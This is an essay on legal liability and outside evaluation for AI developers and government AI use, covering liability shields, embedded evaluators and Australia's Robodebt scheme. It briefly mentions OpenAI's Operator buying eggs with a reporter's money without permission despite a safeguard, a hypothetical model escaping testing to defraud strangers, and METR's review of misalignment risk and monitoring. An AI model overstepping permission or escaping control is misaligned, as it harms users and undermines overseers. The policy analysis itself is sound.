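For ordinary accidents, insurance could still make developers safer, but only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one and charge the careless one more. A boiler inspector can recognize a dangerous boiler, but no insurer has decades of claims to show which AI safety measures prevent accidents, and an inspection can become outdated when the developer updates the model. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff draw pessimistic lessons for AI from the history of liability and insurance for computer security. An insurer also pays nothing above the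 policy limit, so a $1 billion policy gives it no more incentive to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe than a $1 billion accident.

### Character.AI runs out of money

A developer can leave victims unpaid even without causing a catastrophe. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In early December, a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, which still needed court approval.

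Suppose that 50 families had valid claims for $5 million each. Even before lawyers and lenders took their share of the $32 million, the families would get only about 13 cents on the dollar. (The number of families and the size of their claims are invented.)

This makes the early ruling about Google more important than it first seemed. If a court can hold a rich partner liable for knowingly helping a startup, victims have someone else to collect from, and the partner has a reason to check what it is supporting. But Google settled, so no court decided whether it was liable. Claims against a founder can also help if the founder became rich before the company failed. Compulsory insurance would be more reliable than claims against partners or founders, at least for harms of this size.

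### Rules before harm

Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do. This is a change from Ramakrishnan's 2024 newspaper article, which called tort law the best way to regulate AI. Ramakrishnan thought then that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but by 2026 they were appearing.

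Weil still had the opposite priority in 2024, putting liability at the center and using other tools to fill the gaps. Regulators know less about frontier AI than the developers do, and nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable system safe. Rules can make a company adopt known precautions, but a company that expects to pay for every harm has a reason to invent better ones. Weil accepts that liability does little about foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts, or about harms with no clear legal victim, such as political disinformation. Liability would also be much less useful if governments took over AI development.

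Weil is right that regulators know too little to be the only source of pressure on developers. But without specifying how to build a safe model, a rule can still require a developer to test for particular dangers, let outsiders check the results and report serious incidents within days. Those requirements would also make lawsuits more effective by giving victims and insurers information they now lack. Weil's plan needs legislation too, since courts are unlikely to adopt it on their own, and even a legislature couldn't override the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages. A legislature that wants to act soon would probably achieve more by requiring disclosure and insurance than by authorizing $10 billion awards.

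## Should AI developers that accept outside evaluation be protected from lawsuits?

A legislature that wants outsiders to check frontier AI developers can require it. It can also offer the developers something in return, and they would probably value protection from lawsuits most. In 2025 and 2026, American lawmakers considered several bills that offered such protection, though some required very little outside checking.

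### Ball's private certifiers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has described this kind of trade in the most detail. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the following steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers. To get a license, a certifier has to show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
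2. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer can choose a certifier or stay out of the scheme.
3. The certifier audits the developer about once a year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. While the certificate lasts, the developer owes no tort damages for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
5. The certifier can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops complying. The commission reviews the certifiers periodically and can revoke the license of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations.

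The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. A developer would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if a model escaped during testing and defrauded strangers. The protection would not block lawsuits under consumer protection and civil rights statutes either, so the state attorneys general who accuse OpenAI of making false safety claims could probably still sue.

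Because a ChatGPT user harmed the survivors of the Florida State University shooting, they probably could not win a lawsuit under such protection unless they proved something worse than ordinary carelessness. It is less clear whether the protection would block the suit by Adam Raine's parents. That would depend on whether a court considered a suicidal teenager's conversations with a chatbot to be misuse.

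Ball's main argument for the shield is that the law already protects companies whose technology is widely used for many purposes. For example, the victims of a telephone swindler can't sue the phone company. Artificial intelligence has even more uses, so Ball thinks that making developers pay for its misuse would come close to making them pay for whatever people do with intelligence. Ball also worries that judges and juries with no technical expertise would write the first safety standards, and that one bad ruling could set American companies back in their competition with China.

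People may also sue the wrong company. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on an Anthropic model. Anthropic would be by far the easiest company for someone harmed by Manus to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm.

AI developers can do more than phone companies to prevent misuse, which weakens the comparison between them. A phone company can't practically listen to every call and disconnect the fraudulent ones, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use it. Ball lists such monitoring among the safeguards for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, though it is often impossible once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. Ball also points out that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Frontier AI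 isn't, so the comparison with those industries supports a shield only if the certifiers are strict.

### Why would a developer choose a strict certifier?

Ball wants several certifiers to compete, because competition should keep costs down and encourage better ways of testing models. But developers have a reason to prefer the most lenient certifier. A similar incentive led to false reports in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors.

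Ball's answer is to penalize all of a certifier's clients if the certifier is too lenient. Suppose companies A and B both use a certifier known to be lenient, and one of B's models causes a major disaster. The commission can revoke the certifier's license, and then A loses its protection from lawsuits as well. Both companies therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier that might lose its license.

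This would work only if developers thought revocation was fairly likely. Suppose the shield is worth $100 million a year to a developer. A strict certifier would make it spend $30 million a year on safeguards and a lenient one only $5 million. If the commission shut down the lenient certifier, the developer would spend two years without protection, at a cost of $200 million. The lenient certifier saves it $25 million a year, so the developer should choose that one unless the chance of a shutdown is more than one in eight each year. (These numbers are invented.)

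The real chance would probably be much lower. Few companies build frontier models, so revoking one license might expose a large part of the industry to lawsuits because of a single firm's accident. Ball concedes that revocation is a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. Under pressure from several large companies, the commission might not use it even then. Ball also doesn't say whether the people hurt by B's model could sue over that disaster, or whether only victims of later disasters could sue.

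To keep certifiers independent, Ball suggests requiring their staff to sell shares in AI companies, limiting how many staff can come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off their boards. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but certifiers would still depend on developers for business. The commission could solve that by assigning certifiers to developers and paying them from a common pool, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors. Developers could then no longer choose the most lenient certifier, but the scheme would lose much of the competition that Ball values.

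### Shields in California and Congress

California's SB 813 would have put something close to Ball's idea into law. Haykel (2025) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the state attorney general would have chartered private bodies to audit developers for serious risks, such as cyberattacks and catastrophes. A developer that passed would have gotten an affirmative defense, which it would have to raise and prove, against California tort suits over personal injury or property damage. That is potentially broader than Ball's shield, which covers only misuse by others.

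Haykel doubts that SB 813's safeguards would be enough. The auditing bodies would need to attract developers to stay in business, so they might compete by being lenient. An audit could go out of date within weeks as models improved. The attorney general could close an auditing body that used obsolete methods, but might not have the technical knowledge to recognize them. Because the scheme was voluntary, the most careless developers could stay out of it.

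The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, relies on an AI system that makes a mistake. In exchange, developers would have to publish detailed information about the system, including its training data, known failures and limits. They would lose the protection if they stopped doing so or acted recklessly or fraudulently.

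Under the RISE Act, a patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis could still sue the doctor, who usually has malpractice insurance, so the patient gives up less than the victims in Ball's scheme. However, the developer would have less reason to fix the model, and the doctor can't fix it. Haykel adds that developers haven't yet settled on what good disclosure looks like, so professionals might take on legal responsibility with incomplete or outdated information.

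Both bills were still proposals when Haykel wrote in August 2025. The RISE Act will lapse with this Congress unless it passes first.

### The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported

The broadest shield was in SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which didn't require an outside audit. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

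To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarizing its tests. These conditions were easy to meet:

- The protocol had to say whether the developer would use outside evaluators, but the developer didn't have to use any.
- The developer could remove trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents.
- It could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.
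- It could satisfy the law by accepting the European Union's rules, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, if it already had a similar protocol.

The last of these would have brought in some outside evaluation, but only if the developer preferred it.

The bill would also have protected developers only from lawsuits over the worst disasters. Suppose an AI agent acting alone breaks into a power company's computers, and its developer was careless but qualified for the shield. Victims could sue the developer for all of the property damage if it came to $900 million, but could collect nothing from the developer if it came to $1.1 billion. One of Ball's suggestions is the reverse, to protect developers from claims over smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, and reduce or remove the protection above that.

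| | Ball's scheme | SB 813 | RISE Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Meets a certifier's standards | Passes outside audits | Publishes details of its system | Publishes a safety protocol and test results |
| Who checks | A private certifier | A private auditing body | No required auditor | No required auditor |
| Which claims it affects | Torts arising from others' misuse | Injury and property damage | Errors when licensed professionals use AI | Certain disasters above the threshold |
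| What ends the protection | Gross negligence, deceit, recklessness or loss of the certificate | Loss of the certificate | Recklessness, fraud or failure to disclose | Intent, recklessness or failure to meet the conditions |

OpenAI told Wired that SB 3444's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI also hoped state laws would shape a national framework. Anthropic called the bill's liability shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Anat Lior said that intent or recklessness isn't the usual standard for companies doing highly dangerous things, and that victims would find intent very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get nearly complete protection for doing very little.

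OpenAI soon changed its position. In written testimony in May 2026, it told the Illinois Senate that it didn't support the liability shield. OpenAI said it had testified for the bill because of its other provisions and had said nothing about the shield, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. However, the bill's sponsor had called the bill an OpenAI initiative. The Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without a recorded committee vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

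### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers already let outsiders examine them without getting protection from lawsuits in return. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

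OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements for four outside organizations to work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on agreed questions and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

METR has already published a fairly critical report, on October 20, reviewing Anthropic's claim that as of July 2026 its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"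 and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

This review is good evidence that an outside evaluator can criticize a developer that gives it access. It is also a strong argument against offering protection from lawsuits now, because if the main reason for thinking a model safe is that it isn't very capable, a certificate for that model is little evidence that the next one is safe.

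Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, have a legal right to see the bank's records, and can get orders enforced when they find something wrong. METR's staff are in a weaker position on most of the five features that determine an overseer's independence.

The company decides which evaluators get access, and without a law requiring access, it could decline to renew the arrangement. Payment may be less of a problem, at least for METR, which has said in the past that it took no payment from developers for its evaluations, although some gave it free use of their models. But an evaluator needs access to unreleased models and internal records to do its work, so it could still worry about offending the company that provides them.

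Redactions can also prevent readers from judging an evaluator's conclusions. When METR estimated in November how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere might be dangerous, but outsiders then have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. Similarly, examples missing from the public version of the October review had led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

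Neither company has to change anything because of a bad report. But publicity may embarrass the company, customers may leave, and a court may use the report as evidence of negligence. Protection from lawsuits would weaken the report's legal effect, because many victims could no longer use a finding of carelessness to sue the developer.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who will speak freely. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

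The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

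It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish people for mishandling secrets, even if they meant well. But whichever account is true, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. That could affect how much OpenAI's new assessors, including METR, learn.

A law could reduce the problem by protecting employees who answer an approved evaluator's questions and making the evaluator responsible for guarding secrets. The company could still fire someone for giving secrets to a competitor, but not for speaking frankly to the evaluator about safety.

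### Evaluation without a shield

Illinois chose to require audits without giving developers immunity in return. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The law requires large frontier developers to publish reports on their models' risks, disclose critical safety incidents and accept an independent audit every year (Hoodline, 2026, *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat*). The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

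New York's lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from their AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, because of industry opposition. But by May 2026 two of the leading developers were willing to support audits, even though they got no legal protection in exchange. This weakens the argument that developers need protection from lawsuits before they will accept outside checks.

The Illinois audits may not be very demanding, though. Transformer explains that they check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. Checking whether the framework is good enough would be more useful, but the auditor would need to know what adequate safety looks like.

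Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, licensed "independent verification organizations" would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. Representatives from both parties introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

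Under the thresholds in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the assessments would apply only to companies that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A smaller company could still train a dangerous model, but few could afford to train the most capable ones.

Fathom (2026), an organization where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the 2025 paper, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and its plan for a competitive market of verifiers. That market could have the same problem with leniency as the one Ball proposed, depending on who chooses and pays the verifiers. But the assessments would be compulsory, so a careless developer above the threshold couldn't opt out. The bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers, which could include the Illinois audits. In that case, the public would be better protected only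 if the federal assessments were at least as good as the audits they replaced.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would give evaluators less official backing. They wouldn't need a license, so a developer could hire an unqualified evaluator, and the government would have no simple way to disqualify an incompetent or dishonest one. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, although The Next Web reported that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

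States are still trying other arrangements. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot program of independent verification organizations. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and it has divided Anthropic from other large technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Evaluations every four months would suit the speed of AI development better than annual ones, but evaluators would also have more repeat business to lose by displeasing the developer.

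### Would victims get a fair bargain?

Earlier liability bargains worked best when whoever controlled the danger paid more as their safety record got worse. A full shield for AI developers would not meet this condition. Under Ball's scheme, a certified developer would pay nothing in tort for misuse of its models, no matter how many criminals they had helped. Its main financial reason to prevent misuse would be the risk of losing its certificate, along with any requirements from its customers and the remaining laws.

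AI evaluators can't yet make up for this missing incentive the way the Food and Drug Administration largely does for vaccines. Haykel cites a case from February 2025, when OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent such purchases. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods concern far more serious dangers and suggest that the science was still immature more than a year later.

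Ball's scheme handles deliberate and reckless conduct better. Its protection excludes gross negligence, which the government's indemnity for nuclear contractors covers. SB 3444 would have protected a grossly negligent developer whose conduct fell short of recklessness.

But unlike workers' compensation and the vaccine program, none of the four proposals gives victims anything reliable in exchange for their right to sue. Someone hurt by a criminal using a certified AI model could sue the criminal, who may be anonymous, abroad or broke. The public might benefit from safer models, but the person the safeguards failed to protect would bear the loss alone.

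Haykel suggests several ways to narrow a shield. One is to cap damages, which would leave developers some reason to prevent harm. The cap would have to be high, because a low one would weaken deterrence most for the worst disasters, and a cap would do little for victims unless developers also had to carry insurance. Another is to protect developers only from claims by customers who contract to use their models. Unlike bystanders, customers can read the terms and refuse the risk. Ball's shield does roughly the reverse, since many of the people hurt by someone else's misuse are bystanders.

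Developers already have some protection from lawsuits by their own users. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a negligence plaintiff who was even 1% at fault generally recovers nothing. In 33 other states, the plaintiff recovers nothing if their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. Haykel points out that developers could often blame the user for giving an agent too much access or unclear instructions.

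Ball offers a weaker alternative to the full shield, in which a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because victims who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness. The presumption might mainly encourage juries to give the certificate more weight. Ball thinks some developers would not bother to join for so little protection, which suggests that the presumption would take less from victims than the full shield would.

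If lawmakers want a more substantial trade, the most promising starting point is Haykel's suggestion to combine outside audits with a no-fault compensation fund. A government fund for oil spills pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. An AI fund could work similarly, paying victims quickly without excusing careless developers. Participation would have to be compulsory, because the safest developers might otherwise stay out to avoid paying for their competitors' accidents. Developers with worse records would have to contribute more, though nobody yet has good data for setting the contributions. In return, lawmakers could cap what a developer owes beyond a large amount of required insurance.

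Until then, Ramakrishnan's proposal to charge extra damages to developers without competent, independent outside evaluators looks like the better way to encourage evaluation. Suppose a developer loses a suit over $100 million of harm. It would owe $100 million if it had such evaluators and $150 million if it didn't, and the victims would receive full compensation either way.

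## Who answers when a government uses advanced AI?

Extra damages might push a private developer to hire outside evaluators, but they would have little effect on a government agency that runs the same model. Even Gabriel Weil, who wants liability at the center of AI policy, calls it a weak tool against governments in *The limits of liability* (2024), because the law shields many of them by default and new AI legislation will often exempt them. Weil thinks waiving immunity wouldn't help much either, since officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. Levinson had made the same argument about damages in general.

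Weil adds that liability would be even weaker if governments nationalized the leading AI companies. In the United States, Weil's own plan would then fail because it relies on strict liability and large punitive damages, and the Federal Tort Claims Act allows neither. A government program to build ever more powerful models would also closely resemble the Nevada nuclear tests, where an appeals court treated decisions about warning the public as protected policy, even if they were careless.

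### Two people harmed by an agency's AI agent

Even if nationalization never happens, a government can harm people with AI it buys. Suppose a federal agency lets an AI agent review disability benefits, and the agent wrongly stops a woman's payments. She can't pay her rent and loses her apartment. Suppose another agent, working for federal investigators, wrongly names a man as a fraud suspect, and officers arrest him. No court appears to have ruled on a case like either of these, so what follows is analysis that a judge could disagree with.

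The woman can probably get her benefits back by appealing within the agency and, if that fails, asking a federal court to review the decision. Compensation for losing the apartment is much harder to get. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), people whose disability benefits had been wrongly stopped tried to sue officials for damages under the Constitution. The Supreme Court refused to allow the claim because Congress had already created an appeals process, even though that process paid nothing for the hardship.

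She would also struggle to sue the United States for negligence. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers wrongs by government employees, and an AI agent probably doesn't count as an employee because it is not a person. She would have to find a human whose carelessness caused the mistake, such as an official who approved the agent without testing it. Her loss was also purely financial, and negligence law seldom compensates such losses. A separate statute excludes many claims over Social Security benefits from the act.

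The agency probably couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper proposes registering every AI agent to an identified person or organization that answers for it. The woman would then know which office to complain to, but registration wouldn't remove the office's immunity.

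The man can't recover for the false accusation itself, because the act bars claims for libel and slander. He can sue over a false arrest by federal officers, but the government would reply that the agent's report gave the officers good reason to arrest him. A judge would find that easier to accept the more accurate the agent usually is. If state police had made the arrest, he could sue them personally, but they would claim qualified immunity, and he would be unlikely to find an earlier case about officers who trusted an AI agent.

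Some people harmed by governments' use of older technology have won money. In 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom police had arrested after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The city also agreed to stop making arrests based only on such a match. Michigan's unemployment agency, using an automated system, falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state's highest court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages under the state constitution, and Michigan settled for $20 million.

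### Is choosing an AI system a policy decision?

Even if the woman found a careless official, the discretionary function exception would bar her from suing over choices based on policy, which would often include the choice of an AI system. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) repeats that nobody can sue the federal government over its discretionary choice of a helicopter design, and a judge could easily treat the design of an AI benefits agent the same way.

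Suppose the agency reviews a million cases a year. One AI agent costs $10 million and wrongly stops 2% of payments, while another costs $40 million and wrongly stops 0.5%. The cheaper one harms 15,000 more people. If each of them loses $4,000 that restored benefits don't cover, the agency has saved $30 million by doing $60 million of extra harm. A private firm that made this choice would be negligent under the Hand formula. But the agency weighed cost against accuracy, which is what courts tend to call policy. (These numbers are invented.)

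The woman would have a better case if a rule had left the agency no choice. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions, and to provide human oversight and a way to appeal. If the agency never tested its agent, her lawyer could argue that it had no discretion to skip the test. But the instructions let agencies waive some requirements and decide much of how they test, so a court might still find that the agency had a choice.

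The hardest question is whether a protected decision to use an AI agent also protects every mistake the agent later makes. The government would say that any system makes some errors and that it accepted them when it chose this one. The woman would say that nobody decided to stop her payments, on policy grounds or otherwise. Her argument seems better, since an agency's decision to buy cars doesn't excuse careless driving. But the driver is an employee and the AI agent isn't, so she would still need to find a human at fault.

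### Suing the company that supplied the AI

The company that supplied the AI agent doesn't have the government's immunity, but it may have two defenses that ordinary companies lack. Both come from cases that didn't involve software.

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the river washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The contractor wasn't liable, because the government had validly authorized the work and the contractor had done only what it was told.

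*Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, but the military's contract required that. The Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment isn't liable under state law for a design defect if three things are true:

- The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
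- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

Contractors tried to widen both defenses in 2026 and lost. GEO Group runs an immigration detention center in Colorado for the federal government. Detainees sued in 2014, alleging that GEO made them clean the common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO said that *Yearsley* gave it immunity. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reprinted by FindLaw), the Supreme Court held on February 25 that *Yearsley* offers only a defense to liability. GEO therefore couldn't immediately appeal the trial judge's rejection of its argument and has to go through the rest of the case first.

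A company with immunity can end a suit early, but one with only a defense may have to hand over documents and face a trial. *Yearsley* never protects unlawful conduct, because the government can't validly authorize a company to break the law.

*Hencely* came two months later. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, blew himself up near the start of a race at an American air base in Afghanistan, killing five people. He worked at the base for one of Fluor's subcontractors. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The military had approved Nayeb's employment despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor, whose staff had left him unsupervised for nearly an hour and let him borrow tools he used to make the bomb.

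Hencely couldn't sue the government, so he sued Fluor under South Carolina law. The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to let the claims go ahead because the government had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor allegedly did. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would blame the military and that a jury would end up judging wartime decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could still protect contractors by statute, as it did for companies that carried out atomic weapons tests.

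If courts apply these rulings to AI, the woman's chances will depend mainly on what the agency told its supplier to do. The table does not cover the other obstacles she faces.

| What went wrong | Suing the government | Suing the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The agency lawfully ordered automatic cutoffs with no human check, and the supplier built that after warning of the errors | Probably protected as policy | Probably protected by *Yearsley* or *Boyle* |
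| The agency bought a standard product with a hidden flaw | The choice of product is probably protected | Neither defense is likely to work |
| The supplier skipped tests that its contract required | Protected unless officials were careless for no policy reason | Neither defense works |
| Agency staff skipped a check that a rule required | The discretionary function exception doesn't apply | The supplier can blame the agency |

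In the first case she has nobody to sue, even though it is the only one in which both the agency and the supplier knew what would happen. Most agencies will probably buy general-purpose models and adapt them, which is closer to the second case. The Court said in *Boyle* that a supplier of a stock model would generally get no protection. For example, if the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

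Courts have also disagreed about whether *Boyle* covers civilian equipment. Even if it doesn't, an AI supplier could argue that the agency caused the harm by ignoring its instructions, that software isn't a product, or that it owes no duty to someone who lost only money. If the work was secret, the government could intervene to block evidence that would reveal state secrets. The plaintiff couldn't use *Bivens* to bring a constitutional claim against the supplier instead, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that it doesn't apply to companies working for the federal government.

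### How Robodebt worked

The best-documented case of a government harming people with an automated system is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It used no advanced AI, and its central step was simple division.

Australians on benefits report their income every two weeks, and their payments depend on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had their income over longer periods. Robodebt spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and lived on benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight, so the system treated her as having hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits.

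The government then asked people, often years later, to explain the difference. If they couldn't, it told them they owed money. It took repayments out of later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$2,000 each.

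Officials had reason to know that this was wrong before it started. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not comply with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 memo to the minister, Scott Morrison, recorded his department's advice that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the cabinet proposal said that no legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), which quotes the later inquiry at length. The cabinet approved it as part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

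### Who stopped it, and who paid

Individuals who appealed to a tribunal were the first to challenge Robodebt successfully. The tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but each decision settled only one person's case. The department did not appeal these decisions or change the scheme. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017, but a senior official misled the investigators, and Robodebt ran for more than two years afterwards.

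Lawsuits ended Robodebt, the Australian government's automated debt-recovery scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. A class action began the same month. The government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts, and in 2021 it paid another A$112 million to settle the class action. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement, thought the victims had a good claim for refunds because the government had no right to keep their money. But he considered their negligence claim weak because he doubted that the government owed them a duty of care. Even though Australia lets people sue its federal government much as they would sue a private person, this waiver of immunity doesn't guarantee that victims of a bad system can win damages.

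Murphy also saw little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that, between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up.

That view became harder to hold after a royal commission reported in July 2023. The commission published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the commission called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found that it had led to at least three known suicides. The documents supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office, a tort that requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both.

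Two victims sought to reopen the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. The 2026 judgment approving this deal says that A$475 million is for compensation, including A$35 million that goes to the company that funded the litigation. About 125,000 people had registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. They can take a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750, or try to prove larger losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that the law firm administering the settlement expects to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, nearly nine years after robodebt ended.

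The second settlement was almost five times as large as the first because of the inquiry's documents. The suit had stopped the scheme and recovered people's money without revealing what officials knew. The inquiry revealed that, but it couldn't order anyone to pay.

The officials themselves lost much less. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), five of them civil servants. The sixth was Morrison, who later became prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The NACC at first declined to investigate, partly because it can't impose sanctions, Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It later reversed that decision and published the results of its investigation on March 11 (NACC, 2026).

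The NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at another department who were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, whom the royal commission had criticized for allowing the cabinet to be misled. It referred nobody to prosecutors. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that the two made key admissions during the investigation that can't be used in a criminal trial. Forcing officials to talk may therefore let an inquiry find out what they did but prevent them from being punished for it.

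Separately, the Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the civil service's code of conduct. It could penalize only the current officials.

Money alone seems unlikely to deter another Robodebt. TRT World puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion, but that apparently includes debts the government cancelled without collecting. Beyond returning people's own money, the government has agreed to pay about A$660 million, which will come from taxpayers. Politics did more than these payments to hold the government to account. Morrison's government lost the 2022 election, and its opponents had strong reason to expose what it had done. They set up the royal commission three months after the election. The attorney general blamed the previous government's "heartless and disastrous policies" when she announced the second settlement (Rowland, *Robodebt Class Action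 Appeal Settlement*).

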